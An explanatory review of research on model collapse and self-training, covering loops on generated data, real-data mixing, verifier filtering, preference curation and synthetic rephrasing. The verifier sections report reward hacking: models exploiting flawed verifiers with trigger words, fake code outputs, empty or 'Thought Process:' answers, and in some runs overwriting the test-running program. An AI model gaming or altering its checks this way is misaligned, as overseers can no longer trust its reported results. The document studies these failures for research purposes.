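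Some features of the setup make the result hard to generalize. The continuations came from beam search, which looks for the most probable text instead of sampling at random, so rare phrasings were less likely to appear from the start. The run with 10% real data made ten passes over the data and the other run made five, so the real data wasn't the only difference between them. Even the loop with no real training text received real text as prompts in every generation.

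### Fixed and fresh real images

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) compared training loops that reuse a fixed set of real data with loops that receive fresh real data. It measured how far the generated images were from real ones overall, how realistic individual images looked (quality), and how much of the real variety the images covered (diversity).

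In the first of their three loops, they trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on 70,000 photographs of faces, then trained each later model only on faces generated by the one before it. A faint cross-hatching, possibly an artifact of the network's architecture, grew stronger with each generation, and the quality and diversity of the images both fell within five generations.

Alemohammad and colleagues also biased the generator towards typical output, because people who publish generated images usually pick the better ones. This preserved quality but made diversity fall faster. In a similar loop with handwritten digits, unbiased sampling produced illegible digits by generation 10, while biased sampling kept them legible but left essentially one version of each.

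In the second loop, each new model trained on all the original photographs plus a growing pool of generated images. The same symptoms appeared more slowly, and Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that fixed real data "only delays the inevitable degradation".

The third loop added fresh real data in every generation. In one simulation, a learner estimated a Gaussian distribution from 100 new real samples and 900 generated ones per generation. Its error settled at the same level whether the first model had trained on 100 real samples or on 1,000. A generator of handwritten digits, trained on 2,000 real and 2,000 generated images per generation, also reached the same final error from different starting points. The error stayed bounded, at a level that depended on the amounts of real and generated data and on the sampling bias.

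A moderate amount of generated data even helped, because it carried information from real samples that the loop had since discarded. If sampling is unbiased, the random-walk formula in the previous section implies that a mean estimated from 100 real and 900 generated samples per generation settles at the accuracy of a mean estimated from 190 real samples. With biased sampling, too much generated data made the result worse than using the 100 real samples alone, and the amount that could be added without harm stopped growing as the supply of real data increased.

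### Keeping all the data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that most earlier experiments had discarded old data, whereas text on the web accumulates. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it.

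The table gives their results as cross-entropy loss on held-out stories. Cross-entropy loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better. In the column "replaced, larger batch", each generation trained on as much text as the accumulated pool would have held, but all of it came from the latest model.

| Model and setup | First model | Generation 4, all data kept | Generation 4, replaced | Generation 4, replaced, larger batch | Generation 10, replaced |
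|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| Same, low-temperature sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not run | 9.85 |
| Same, one fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 | 3.72 |
| Same, one fifth of the stories, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | not run | not run |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run | not run |

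Replacing the original stories with generated text made every model worse, and a larger batch of generated text only slowed the decline. Low-temperature sampling, which favors the most probable words, raised the loss to 9.85 (a perplexity of about 19,000) under replacement but was harmless when the original stories stayed in the training data.

Under accumulation the loss fell, more likely because of extra training than because the models learned anything from the generated stories. The first models were undertrained, and by generation 4 the accumulating models got about four times as many training steps. With one fifth of the stories, adding three generated collections reduced the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, while going over the original stories three times reduced it to 1.99. TinyStories was itself generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "real" data in this experiment means only the collection the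 loop started with.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference with a linear regression, extending earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. A learner estimates $d$ coefficients from $T$ samples with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, generates new noisy outcomes from its estimate, and fits again. The expected test error after $n$ rounds of fitting is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times
\begin{cases}
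n & \text{if new data replaces old,}\\[2pt]
1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n & \text{if a growing generated batch replaces old,}\\[2pt]
1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots+\tfrac1{n^2} & \text{if everything accumulates.}
\end{cases}$$

Under accumulation, the noise from round $i$ makes up a fraction $1/i$ of the pool, so it adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. Summed over all rounds, these terms never exceed $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the original under replacement, 2.9 times with growing batches and 1.55 times under accumulation. Keeping the data therefore limits how much the error grows, but the error never returns to its original value.

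The other experiments were less reassuring. A model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules stayed roughly stable over eight generations of accumulation. But a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses images and learns to generate new ones) kept getting worse at generating faces, though far more slowly than under replacement. Its faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. The network could still reproduce glasses from a photograph of someone wearing them, so it had kept the ability to represent this detail even though it had almost stopped generating it.

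### Prevention or delay in the same curve

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also reinterpreted the earlier face experiment. They think the error levels off in the loop with fixed photographs, which supports the view that the photographs prevent collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues had concluded that the photographs only delay it.

The loop ran for only about six generations, which is probably too few to decide. The regression leaves out the systematic error $d$ from the previous section, which an architectural artifact like cross-hatching could add in every generation. If the loop keeps everything and adds equal batches, that error alone grows by generation $n$ to

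$$d\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n\right).$$

This sum has no upper limit. It is 2.45$d$ after six generations, 3.1$d$ after twelve and 5.2$d$ after a hundred. Between the fifth and sixth generations it rises by only 7%, so it would look very much like a plateau on a plot with six points. The slow worsening of the face autoencoder fits this pattern too, although other explanations are possible.

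### Small shares of generated data

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), a theoretical paper, Dohmatob and colleagues reached the more pessimistic conclusion that lasting degradation occurs even when a constant fraction of the data is real. The die example shows how a small share of synthetic data can cause this. Suppose 99% of the rolls come from a fair die and 1% from a model that produces a 6 in 30% of its rolls. A learner that copies this mixture will overestimate the probability of a 6 by 0.13 percentage points on average, however many rolls it gets. In a small dataset, much larger chance errors hide this bias. At about 78,000 rolls, the typical chance error has shrunk to the size of the bias, and from then on more data of the same kind brings little improvement.

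This doesn't contradict the mixture equation, because there each synthetic batch comes from a better model than the last, while here the synthetic rolls always come from the same flawed model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also asked whether a model gets worse than its predecessors, whereas the die example compares a model with one trained on the same amount of purely real data. A loop can avoid getting worse over generations and still produce a worse model than that amount of real data would.

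According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), Quentin Bertrand and colleagues had already found that loops need not collapse if they keep a fixed real dataset and the synthetic share is low enough.

A developer can also change how much each kind of data counts. Hengzhi He, Shirong Xu and Guang Cheng studied this in *Golden Ratio Weighting Prevents Model Collapse* (2025), for loops that receive fresh real data. Take a learner that estimates a mean from equal numbers of real and generated samples, and let $w$ be the weight of the real ones. If one batch has sampling variance $s$, the long-run variance $v$ satisfies

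$$v = w^2 s + (1-w)^2 (v+s).$$

Solving for $v$ and minimizing gives $w^2+w-1=0$, so the best weight for the real data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The learner then does as well as it would with 1.62 times as many real samples and no generated ones, compared with 1.5 times under equal weighting. The gain is larger when real data is scarce. With 100 real and 900 generated samples per generation, the best weight for the real samples is 28% instead of 10%, which raises the effective sample from 190 to about 354. Reweighting takes little extra work, but it requires knowing which samples are real, and the real samples would need a higher weight if the generator had a systematic bias.

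### What counts as collapse

Several of these disagreements are partly about what "collapse" means. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its distribution bears little resemblance to the original. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as convergence to a single token. Alemohammad and colleagues call a loop "MAD" (Model Autophagy Disorder) if the expected distance between its models' distribution and the real one grows with each generation. In their regression, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count an error as collapse only if it grows without limit.

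The regression that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on accumulating data therefore counts as MAD, because its error rises in every round, from 1 to 1.25 to 1.36 and so on. It avoids collapse by the other definition, because the error never passes 1.64. The autoencoder that stopped generating glasses looks like early collapse, even though they list it among the cases where accumulation works.

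Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed the competing definitions of model collapse in 2025 and identified at least four phenomena behind the term: unlimited error, convergence to one or a few kinds of output, convergence to uniformity, and the amplification of artifacts. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) calls it mitigation when performance levels off below the first model's, and reserves "prevention" for better results. By that standard, accumulating data in the regression counts as mitigation.

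Full accumulation requires more computation every generation because the training set keeps growing. In *Collapse or Thrive* (2025), Joshua Kazdan and colleagues also tested a pool that kept growing while each model trained on a sample of fixed size. Performance declined slowly, whereas it stayed stable under full accumulation and fell rapidly under replacement. Developers with limited computing budgets may be closer to this case, since they can't train on everything they have collected.

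### Inherited weights and repeated random numbers

Researchers have found that details of the training software can affect the speed of drift as much as the data does. One such detail is whether each generation starts from the same pretrained model or from the previous generation's model. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two over fifty generations, again with OPT-125m. In each generation, the model continued 1,000 short passages of technical documentation, and the next model trained only on those continuations.

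Gu and colleagues converted the models' answers to a fixed set of prompts into embeddings, which are lists of 384 numbers that represent meaning, and measured how much of the 384-dimensional space the answers filled. On their logarithmic scale, the measure fell by 151 when training restarted from the original model and by 1,537 when each model inherited its predecessor's weights. Averaged over the dimensions, these are losses of about a third and 98%, respectively. A second, more conservative measure fell by only 2.4 when models inherited weights, which they attribute to the measure's insensitivity.

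Restarting each generation from the original weights keeps some outside signal in the loop even when no real text remains in the training set, because those weights came from training on real text. Each restart also discards the parameter changes of earlier generations, so errors carry forward only through the generated text.

Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found no such difference over five generations in the one model they checked, StableLM-2-1.6B. Their test may have been too short, because the decline in Gu and colleagues' inheriting loop sped up only around generation 20. The training also differed, with one pass over the data per generation against five.

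Liu and Han's main finding is that reusing a random seed can make some tokens increasingly common over repeated training. To choose each token, the generation software they used draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides the token's probability by that number, and picks the token with the highest result. The seed determines these numbers. If thousands of prompts share a seed, they all get the same numbers at the same positions, so a token with a very small number at position 12 appears there in many unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes the token more probable. If the next round of generation uses the same seed, the token gets the same small number and is picked even more often.

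With StableLM-2-1.6B, reusing one seed reduced the share of distinct four-word sequences from 98% to 15% in three generations. Changing the shared seed every generation kept the share at 95%. Seven models, with about one to four billion parameters, had lost variety quickly, and giving every prompt its own seed kept the share at 98% or higher in all of them.

Some experiments that reported rapid collapse may therefore have measured this software effect. Liu and Han found the pattern in Kazdan and colleagues' released code. In one generation of that experiment's published data, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. This doesn't show how much the repetition affected Kazdan and colleagues' conclusions. The effect can't explain Shumailov and colleagues' result, because they used beam search, which doesn't involve random draws.

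Separate seeds didn't stop drift either. Five of the eight models Liu and Han tested still changed slowly, and three became incoherent. By the third generation, one of those three, Granite-3.3-2B, was producing strings of brackets and punctuation. Nearly all its sequences were still distinct, so measuring variety alone would have missed the failure.

### Larger models and gains without a checker

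Most of these models are tiny by current standards. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used larger ones, OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which perform competitively on ordinary tests but are still far smaller than the leading systems. In each of three rounds, a model generated a billion tokens and then continued training on them. Each generated text started from 0, 3 or 64 tokens of real text.

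The smaller model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. The larger model lost more, but it also trained with a higher learning rate, which determines how far each step changes the weights. Longer real prompts helped the smaller model a little and the larger one hardly at all, which suggests that a real prompt adds little outside signal when the model writes everything after it.

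A control run tested whether any extra training would cause the decline. With a billion tokens of curated real text, the smaller model improved to 60.6 and the larger one stayed at 65.3. Selecting texts by how predictable they were to the model produced no gains. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that reported successes in self-training probably come from human-designed pipelines, whose prompts, filters and task choices bring in outside knowledge. Their experiments support the view that self-training without this knowledge doesn't produce gains, but they didn't test which human choices make a successful pipeline work.

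In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, write five million tokens without a prompt, then trained it on this text without filtering for correctness. Its scores rose on tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. Some of the improvement lasted through all forty passes over the text, but the largest gain in mathematics disappeared with further training. Training on ordinary real text mostly did not produce the same gains.

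The same procedure didn't improve LLaMA-3.2-1B at mathematics and made it worse at programming. Qwen2.5-0.5B learned most from its own output, less from that of a larger model in the same series, and still less from that of a newer, more capable Qwen model with a different training recipe. Text from LLaMA often harmed it. Alemohammad and colleagues infer that self-training brings out abilities a model already has but doesn't fully use. This fits the earlier point that more computation can extract information from data without adding any. Because such abilities can run out, a gain in one round is weak evidence about how a loop will perform over many rounds.

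Another test in the same paper shows that a model's scores can improve while it drifts from the real distribution. When Pythia-6.9B trained on its own text, its score on a science test rose by about 2.5 points. But the number of real passages that researchers could make it reproduce word for word fell from about 540 to 34, and it gave lower probability to the true continuations of real text. Less memorization is good for privacy, but it is also part of the drift, which the benchmark score didn't reflect.

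Factual accuracy may be especially vulnerable. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic training data, refers to a "fluency-versus-facts divergence" in earlier language-model experiments, where text stays fluent but becomes less accurate. The basilica in Buenos Aires is an example. Nakamura and colleagues' scores allow a rough check of this pattern. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote without a prompt, its score on factual questions fell from 29.0 to 26.0, while its score for choosing a plausible next sentence fell only from 81.3 to 80.9. In the larger model, both scores fell by 1.5 points, so the evidence for a general pattern is mixed.

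### How much a short experiment can show

Short experiments can show that a loop is deteriorating and which of two data rules makes it deteriorate faster. For example, *ForTIFAI* (2025) trained LLaMA and Gemma models over six stages with different loss functions, the formulas that turn prediction errors into training adjustments. All versions lost accuracy, but for LLaMA, two formulas that account for the model's confidence preserved considerably more accuracy than the standard one. This is evidence of slower decline, but it doesn't show where the decline ends.

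A lack of visible decline is harder to interpret. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, studied simple distributions and found, as with the die, that forgetting takes a long time when each generation has many samples. A large company's loop could therefore look stable for years without any grounding. The choice of measurement can also hide decline. In *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), standard validation scores stayed steady at first while the models' predictions became less varied, and severe degradation came late.

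The best short test is probably to start several loops from different models and see whether they converge, as Alemohammad and colleagues did with fresh images. If they converge, the real data is determining the end state; otherwise, the initial errors are still present. The test is quick only when the share of real data is large. By the mixture equation, a loop with half real data keeps 3% of an initial difference after five generations, while a loop with 1% real data keeps 95% and would take about 345 generations to reach 3%.

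## Experiments that filter generated data with a checker

Nakamura and colleagues credited human-designed filters with part of self-training's success. Even if the model writes all of the training data, these filters can add outside signal to the loop by selecting which of the model's answers its successor learns from in each round.

### How selection adds information

Suppose a generator answers questions correctly 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier keeps 540 of the 600 right ones and 80 of the 400 wrong ones, so 87% of the kept set is right. The verdicts add information from outside the generator, on average about 0.39 bits each about whether an answer is right. A perfect verifier would supply 0.97 bits per verdict, and one that accepted answers at random would supply none.

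If each successor is right as often as its training data, the second round starts from 87%. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 90/20, or 4.5, so the model is right 97% of the time after the second round and more than 99% after the third.

This assumes that the verifier makes its mistakes at random, so that a kind of error it misses once will probably be caught later. Suppose instead that it always accepts the same fifth of the wrong answers, perhaps those that share a common misconception, and always rejects the others. The first round has the same result, with 87% of the kept answers right. But the verifier always accepts the errors that remain, while still rejecting a tenth of the right answers, so the share of right answers falls to 86%, then to about 85%, and drops below half in round 20. Measuring the two verifiers' error rates before training would show no difference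 between them.

### When an imperfect verifier is enough

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how bad a verifier can be in the random case. Their learner is a simple classifier that sorts examples into two classes, using labels from a generator that is wrong a fraction $p$ of the time. The verifier accepts a fraction $\phi$ of the correct labels and $\psi$ of the incorrect ones. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate if

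$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if $p$ is above that threshold. At the threshold, right and wrong labels are equally common in the kept set. For the verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, it is 82%, so the generator could be wrong four times out of five. This is so lenient because the classifier follows the majority of its labels, whereas a model that imitates its data also imitates the errors. The theorem covers a single round and assumes that the verifier judges each example independently.

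They then trained a small transformer to compute the eigenvalues of matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). After training on 200,000 worked examples, 20% of its answers were within 1% of the correct values. When it generated 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19%. The model's probabilities therefore did not reliably identify its accurate answers.

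A successor trained on ten million unfiltered answers did worse than the generator, while filtering with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. Filtering with a verifier that accepted every good answer and about half of the bad ones was roughly enough for the successor to match the generator. The formula predicted that the verifier would have to accept fewer than a quarter of the bad ones, so it somewhat overstated how strict the verifier had to be in this experiment.

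Feng and colleagues' news experiment suggests that being better at a task doesn't make a model better at judging another model's attempts. They trained Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of human-written summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. Training on the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones worked better than training on the full set of human summaries, but this verifier relied on the human summaries. Selection by Llama-3, which writes better summaries than the generator, worked about as well as random selection, and selection by the generator itself worked better than both. The researchers suggest that the generator picked easy-to-learn examples, and they note that it had gained access to new articles, which are also outside signal.

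### Where a filtered loop ends up

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, followed filtered loops over many rounds. Their theory concerns a linear regression with true coefficients $\theta^\star$. The verifier has its own idea of the coefficients, $\theta_c$, which they call its "knowledge center", and accepts a generated point $(x,y)$ if

$$|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\|x\|+\sigma_c .$$

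Here $r$ sets how strict the verifier is and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$ is the verifier's bias.

Suppose real sentences average 20 words, with a standard deviation of 5, and a model that has seen very little text estimates the average at 16. The verifier accepts sentences of 17 to 27 words, a range centered on 22. In large batches, the accepted sentences average 20.4 words, so the next model, trained on them, is almost exactly right. Further rounds move the average toward the center of the verifier's range, first to 21.5, then to 21.9, until it settles at 22. The final model is more accurate than the original but less accurate than the one after a single round.

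Yi and colleagues prove the general version. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between the estimate and the verifier's center after $k$ rounds. For some $\rho$ below one,

$$D_{k+1}\le\rho^2D_k+\frac{\rho\,p\,\sigma^2}{n_k},$$

where $p$ is the number of coefficients, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $n_k$ the number of accepted samples per direction. Without the second term, the distance would shrink exponentially. That term is sampling noise, which vanishes if the batches grow without limit. A stricter verifier gets the loop to $\theta_c$ faster but doesn't change the destination. So error is corrected only if $\theta_c=\theta^\star$, and otherwise it is redirected, as with a biased source in the mixture equation.

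Filtering helps at first because a model trained on little data has large random errors, and the filter removes more of that error than it adds in bias. Once the random error is gone, only the bias is left. The result also depends on the verifier having both an upper and a lower limit on the values it accepts. Yi and colleagues show that when the model estimates a single number and the verifier rejects only values that are too high, the estimate reaches ever lower values without limit.

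One image experiment started with a generator of handwritten digits trained on only 500 real images. The verifier was a network trained to distinguish real digits from generated ones, and in each round it kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that it rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, the best filtered loop had improved its FID, a measure of distance from real images, to 21.2. A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.6, and unfiltered loops deteriorated badly. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or even got worse. When the generator itself started with all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but did not improve the generator, presumably because the verifier had no further information to add.

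In a related run of 50 rounds, a second measure, based on how probable the model makes real images, improved for about 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, while FID kept improving in the later rounds. The second measure ended at a loss of about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real images. The loop produced the sharp, clean digits that the verifier rewarded, at the expense of something the verifier didn't test. Larger batches sped up the early gains but led to about the same final value.

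For text, they had SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, summarize news articles for 15 rounds, keeping the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with human ones. Scores rose and then levelled off, while an unfiltered loop hovered around its initial score. This is weaker evidence than the image result because the verifier used human reference summaries, and because the test used the same word-overlap score as the filter, so the test could hardly have revealed a bias in that score. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a reversal that fits the theory better. Loops with reward-based filtering and a constant amount of data per round first improved and then degraded, whereas loops with growing amounts mostly kept improving.

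### Mistakes that a model can learn to exploit

Modern reasoning models are trained with a faster version of this loop, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a verifier scores them, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely, often over hundreds of steps. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used this method to train two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on long sums of decimal numbers. They could compute every answer exactly, so they could add chosen mistakes to a perfect verifier and see the effect of each.

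| Mistake added to the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Delay, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Delay, similar final level |
| Rejects every answer in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Plateau at a lower level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Plateau at a lower level |
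| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse to near zero |

Wrongly rejecting good answers did surprisingly little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid the rejections. When the verifier rejected English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Wrongly accepting bad answers was much more dangerous. Rewarding the word "Certainly" only removed the incentive to improve, because the word mostly appeared before sound reasoning. Rewarding "Python" led the model to write imitation code followed by an invented output, and training reinforced that habit until it replaced real arithmetic.

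The verifier's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The verifier then made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, probably because all the remaining mistakes pushed the model in the same direction. In Yi and colleagues' theory, a one-sided limit causes the same problem.

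### Proof checkers and executed code

A proof checker is the closest thing to an unbiased verifier. Lean, a widely used one, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) recounts how theorem provers have long used Lean or similar programs for expert iteration, in which a model attempts problems of suitable difficulty and trains on its successes.

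Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran such a loop for 200 rounds. They started with 3,323 problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. In every round, one copy of the model attempted each problem eight times. A second copy wrote easier problems related to the ones still unsolved, and a third, which didn't change during the run, rated these new problems for relevance and clarity. Lean checked all the proofs. After 6.3 million generated outputs, the small model had solved more of the original problems than a 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts at each. By fitting a curve to the results, they estimated that the model's eventual solve rate would be 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

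The model trained on these problems, so the figures don't measure how well it handles new ones. The proofs are still valid. For validity, this loop has the *corrected* outcome, since no invalid proof can enter the training data however long it runs. The checker also doesn't limit how many theorems the loop can prove. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially if theorems are well enough connected to one another.

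Lean can't check whether a theorem is worth proving, and the invented problems drifted when no copy of the model rated them. More than 80% came to have conclusions joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions became almost ten times as long. The model could prove more of these problems, but they helped it less, and its projected solve rate fell modestly, from 67.1% to 65.5%. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 machine-translated problems and had another model remove those that translation errors had made unprovable.

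Software tests are less complete than proofs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, which is the pattern that eventually ruined the loop in the misconception example. Yet a small coding model trained on 250 tasks with such tests improved, and the amount of rewarded wrong code stayed flat. One likely reason is that tests seldom reject correct programs. If the verifier in the misconception example accepted every right answer, the errors it missed would have no advantage over right answers, and the share of right answers would stay at 88%. Executed tests therefore usually lead to *bounded* error, and the bound depends on what the tests leave out.

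This holds only while the model cannot alter the verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of experiments on flawed verifiers, includes one in which models could overwrite the program that ran the tests. They learned to do so in four of fourteen runs, and at the peak 80% to 90% of their attempts overwrote it.

### People who choose what they like

People know things that a model doesn't, and an expert who looks up each claim can correct a self-training loop much as a test suite does. Most human selection is less rigorous. Image services such as Midjourney offer four pictures per request, users pick one, and the picks end up in public datasets. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when models train on such picks repeatedly.

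In their model, each image $x$ has an appeal $r(x)$, and the chance that a user picks it is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. If users choose from very large sets, one generation changes the distribution to

$$p_{t+1}(x)\propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)},$$

and $t$ generations multiply the original probabilities by $e^{t\,r(x)}$. Small preferences therefore compound. Suppose two styles start out equally common and people prefer one of them 52.5% of the time. After 50 generations, that style makes up 99.3% of the output.

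Ferbach and colleagues prove that average appeal rises to the highest level the first model could reach and that variation in appeal disappears. All images tied for the highest appeal survive, and the rest are lost. The result matches reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to fit models to people's preferences, with a penalty for moving away from the original model that shrinks as $1/t$. In that sense, people who post their favorite pictures are unintentionally training future models.

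They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a classifier in place of people. When the classifier favored airplanes, the loop was producing little else within ten rounds. When it favored images of any class that it could classify confidently, the ten classes still became steadily more unequal, because some kinds of object are easier to recognize than others.

Preference filtering thus steers a loop towards the taste of whoever chooses. That group can be narrow. Ferbach and colleagues mention an image dataset whose documentation warns that its raters came mostly from rich Western countries. Real data limits the effect. With two real images for every filtered one, the classes stayed roughly balanced while average appeal still rose somewhat. If users choose among $K$ images, the proof that the effect has a fixed limit requires the selected images to make up less than $1/K$ of the training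 data, or under a quarter for sets of four. Real data gives less protection against sabotage. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data failed to offset malicious selection.

### Models that judge models

A stronger model can pass on what it knows through its verdicts, as the digit verifier did. If Yi and colleagues are right, the loop also picks up the judge's errors, so the outcome is again *redirected*. Training can also exploit unknown weaknesses in the judge. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run with a language model as judge in which 94% of the outputs became just the words "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted them. In another experiment, half of the runs collapsed, and most of the wrongly accepted answers were empty.

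When the model judges itself, the verdicts may contain no outside signal. Zenil and colleagues warn that rising scores can then reflect growing agreement within the model family instead of growing competence. Such a filter can still remove obvious garbage and bring out abilities the model wasn't fully using, so the loop may improve for a while. But if the judge changes along with the generator, nothing keeps either from drifting, and collapse is at best *deferred*. A frozen copy of the original model is a safer judge because its standards don't change. It should keep the loop near its starting point, which makes the error *bounded*.

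Bailey and colleagues got useful ratings from a copy of the same model, but those ratings also depended on outside signal. The researchers had studied the copy's results over a long trial run and rewritten its instructions whenever they noticed a flaw in the invented problems, so some of its judgement came from them. Lean still decided which proofs were valid.

### Subjects without a reliable verifier

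Most tasks people give language models have no proof checker. Yang and colleagues point out that creative writing and open-ended questions can have several good answers, whose quality depends on context or long-term consequences, and that a learned judge only approximates what people want. If long loops exploit every consistent mistake a verifier makes, their success in mathematics may be weak evidence that they will work in history or medicine.

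The argument that judging is easier than writing, and that Feng and colleagues' threshold leaves plenty of room for error, is a good one for a single round. It is much less convincing for a long loop, where the kind of mistake matters more than how often mistakes occur. Better judges only partly help. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two model judges that scored medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. The weaker judge agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. The stronger judge reduced exploitation, but throughout training it still gave the model new credit for meeting some criteria that the panel judged unmet.

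A more promising reply is to combine an easy-to-run but flawed verifier with an occasional independent audit. In the misconception example, the ratio of wrong to right answers grows by about 11% per round, or by a factor of 2.9 in ten rounds. An expert who caught 80% of the wrong answers every tenth round would cut that ratio by a factor of five, more than offsetting the growth. If the ratio doubled every round, the expert would have to check the answers every second round.

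Egashira and colleagues found much the same pattern when they alternated their flawed verifiers with a perfect one. When they used the perfect verifier once every ten steps, most of the flawed verifiers that had caused plateaus only delayed improvement. In the case that had led to collapse, this schedule only slowed the decline, and they had to use the perfect verifier every second step to prevent collapse. The models usually kept the rewarded habit but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

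An audit still needs a correct answer to check against. Doctors can follow up on a diagnosis and forecasters can wait for the outcome, but the answer may come too late for a loop that runs every month. For a short story, the audit only adds another opinion, so the loop would converge on the auditors' taste.

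## Large trials of text generated from real documents

In subjects without a proof checker or a test suite, existing human-written documents are the easiest outside signal to get. Several groups have tested how much a model can learn from machine-written versions of these documents. They use a generator to rewrite or expand the originals, train a new model once on the result, and compare it with models trained on natural text. Each trial is at most one round of a self-training loop, but the larger ones use far more data than the repeated-training experiments.

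### From a web page to training data

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared rephrased text with freely generated text. Their rephrasing pipeline had four steps:

1. Choose documents. They sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and didn't screen them for quality.
2. Prompt a generator. They gave each page to Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it either for clear, well-organized English in the style of Wikipedia or for a conversation of questions and answers.
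3. Filter the output. They used a few simple automatic rules.
4. Mix it with natural text. They shuffled the rewrites together with untouched web pages in fixed proportions.

The same generator also wrote textbook chapters of about 450 tokens. It received keywords and outlines derived from web pages, along with instructions about the intended reader. The rest of the content had to come from what the generator had learned in training.

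### Rewrites and textbooks compared

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. In the main comparison, synthetic text made up none, one third, two thirds or all of the training data. They measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and 14 other domains.

Models trained only on rewrites did no better than models trained only on ordinary web pages. But at the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewrites and two thirds web pages reached the same loss as web-only models five to ten times faster, and two thirds rewrites worked about as well. Models trained only on textbook chapters did notably worse than web-only models. Models trained on one third textbook chapters overtook web-only models only after about 20 billion tokens, and those trained on two thirds stayed behind.

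This is good evidence that giving the generator the document matters, since both cases used the same generator and web archive. The comparison is imperfect because the textbooks also differed in style from most of the test material, and a model can lose points for style even if its facts are right. The web pages were also an easy baseline to beat. Kang and colleagues liken their Wikipedia-style rewriting to aggressive filtering, so some of the speed-up may have come from cleaning up bad pages.

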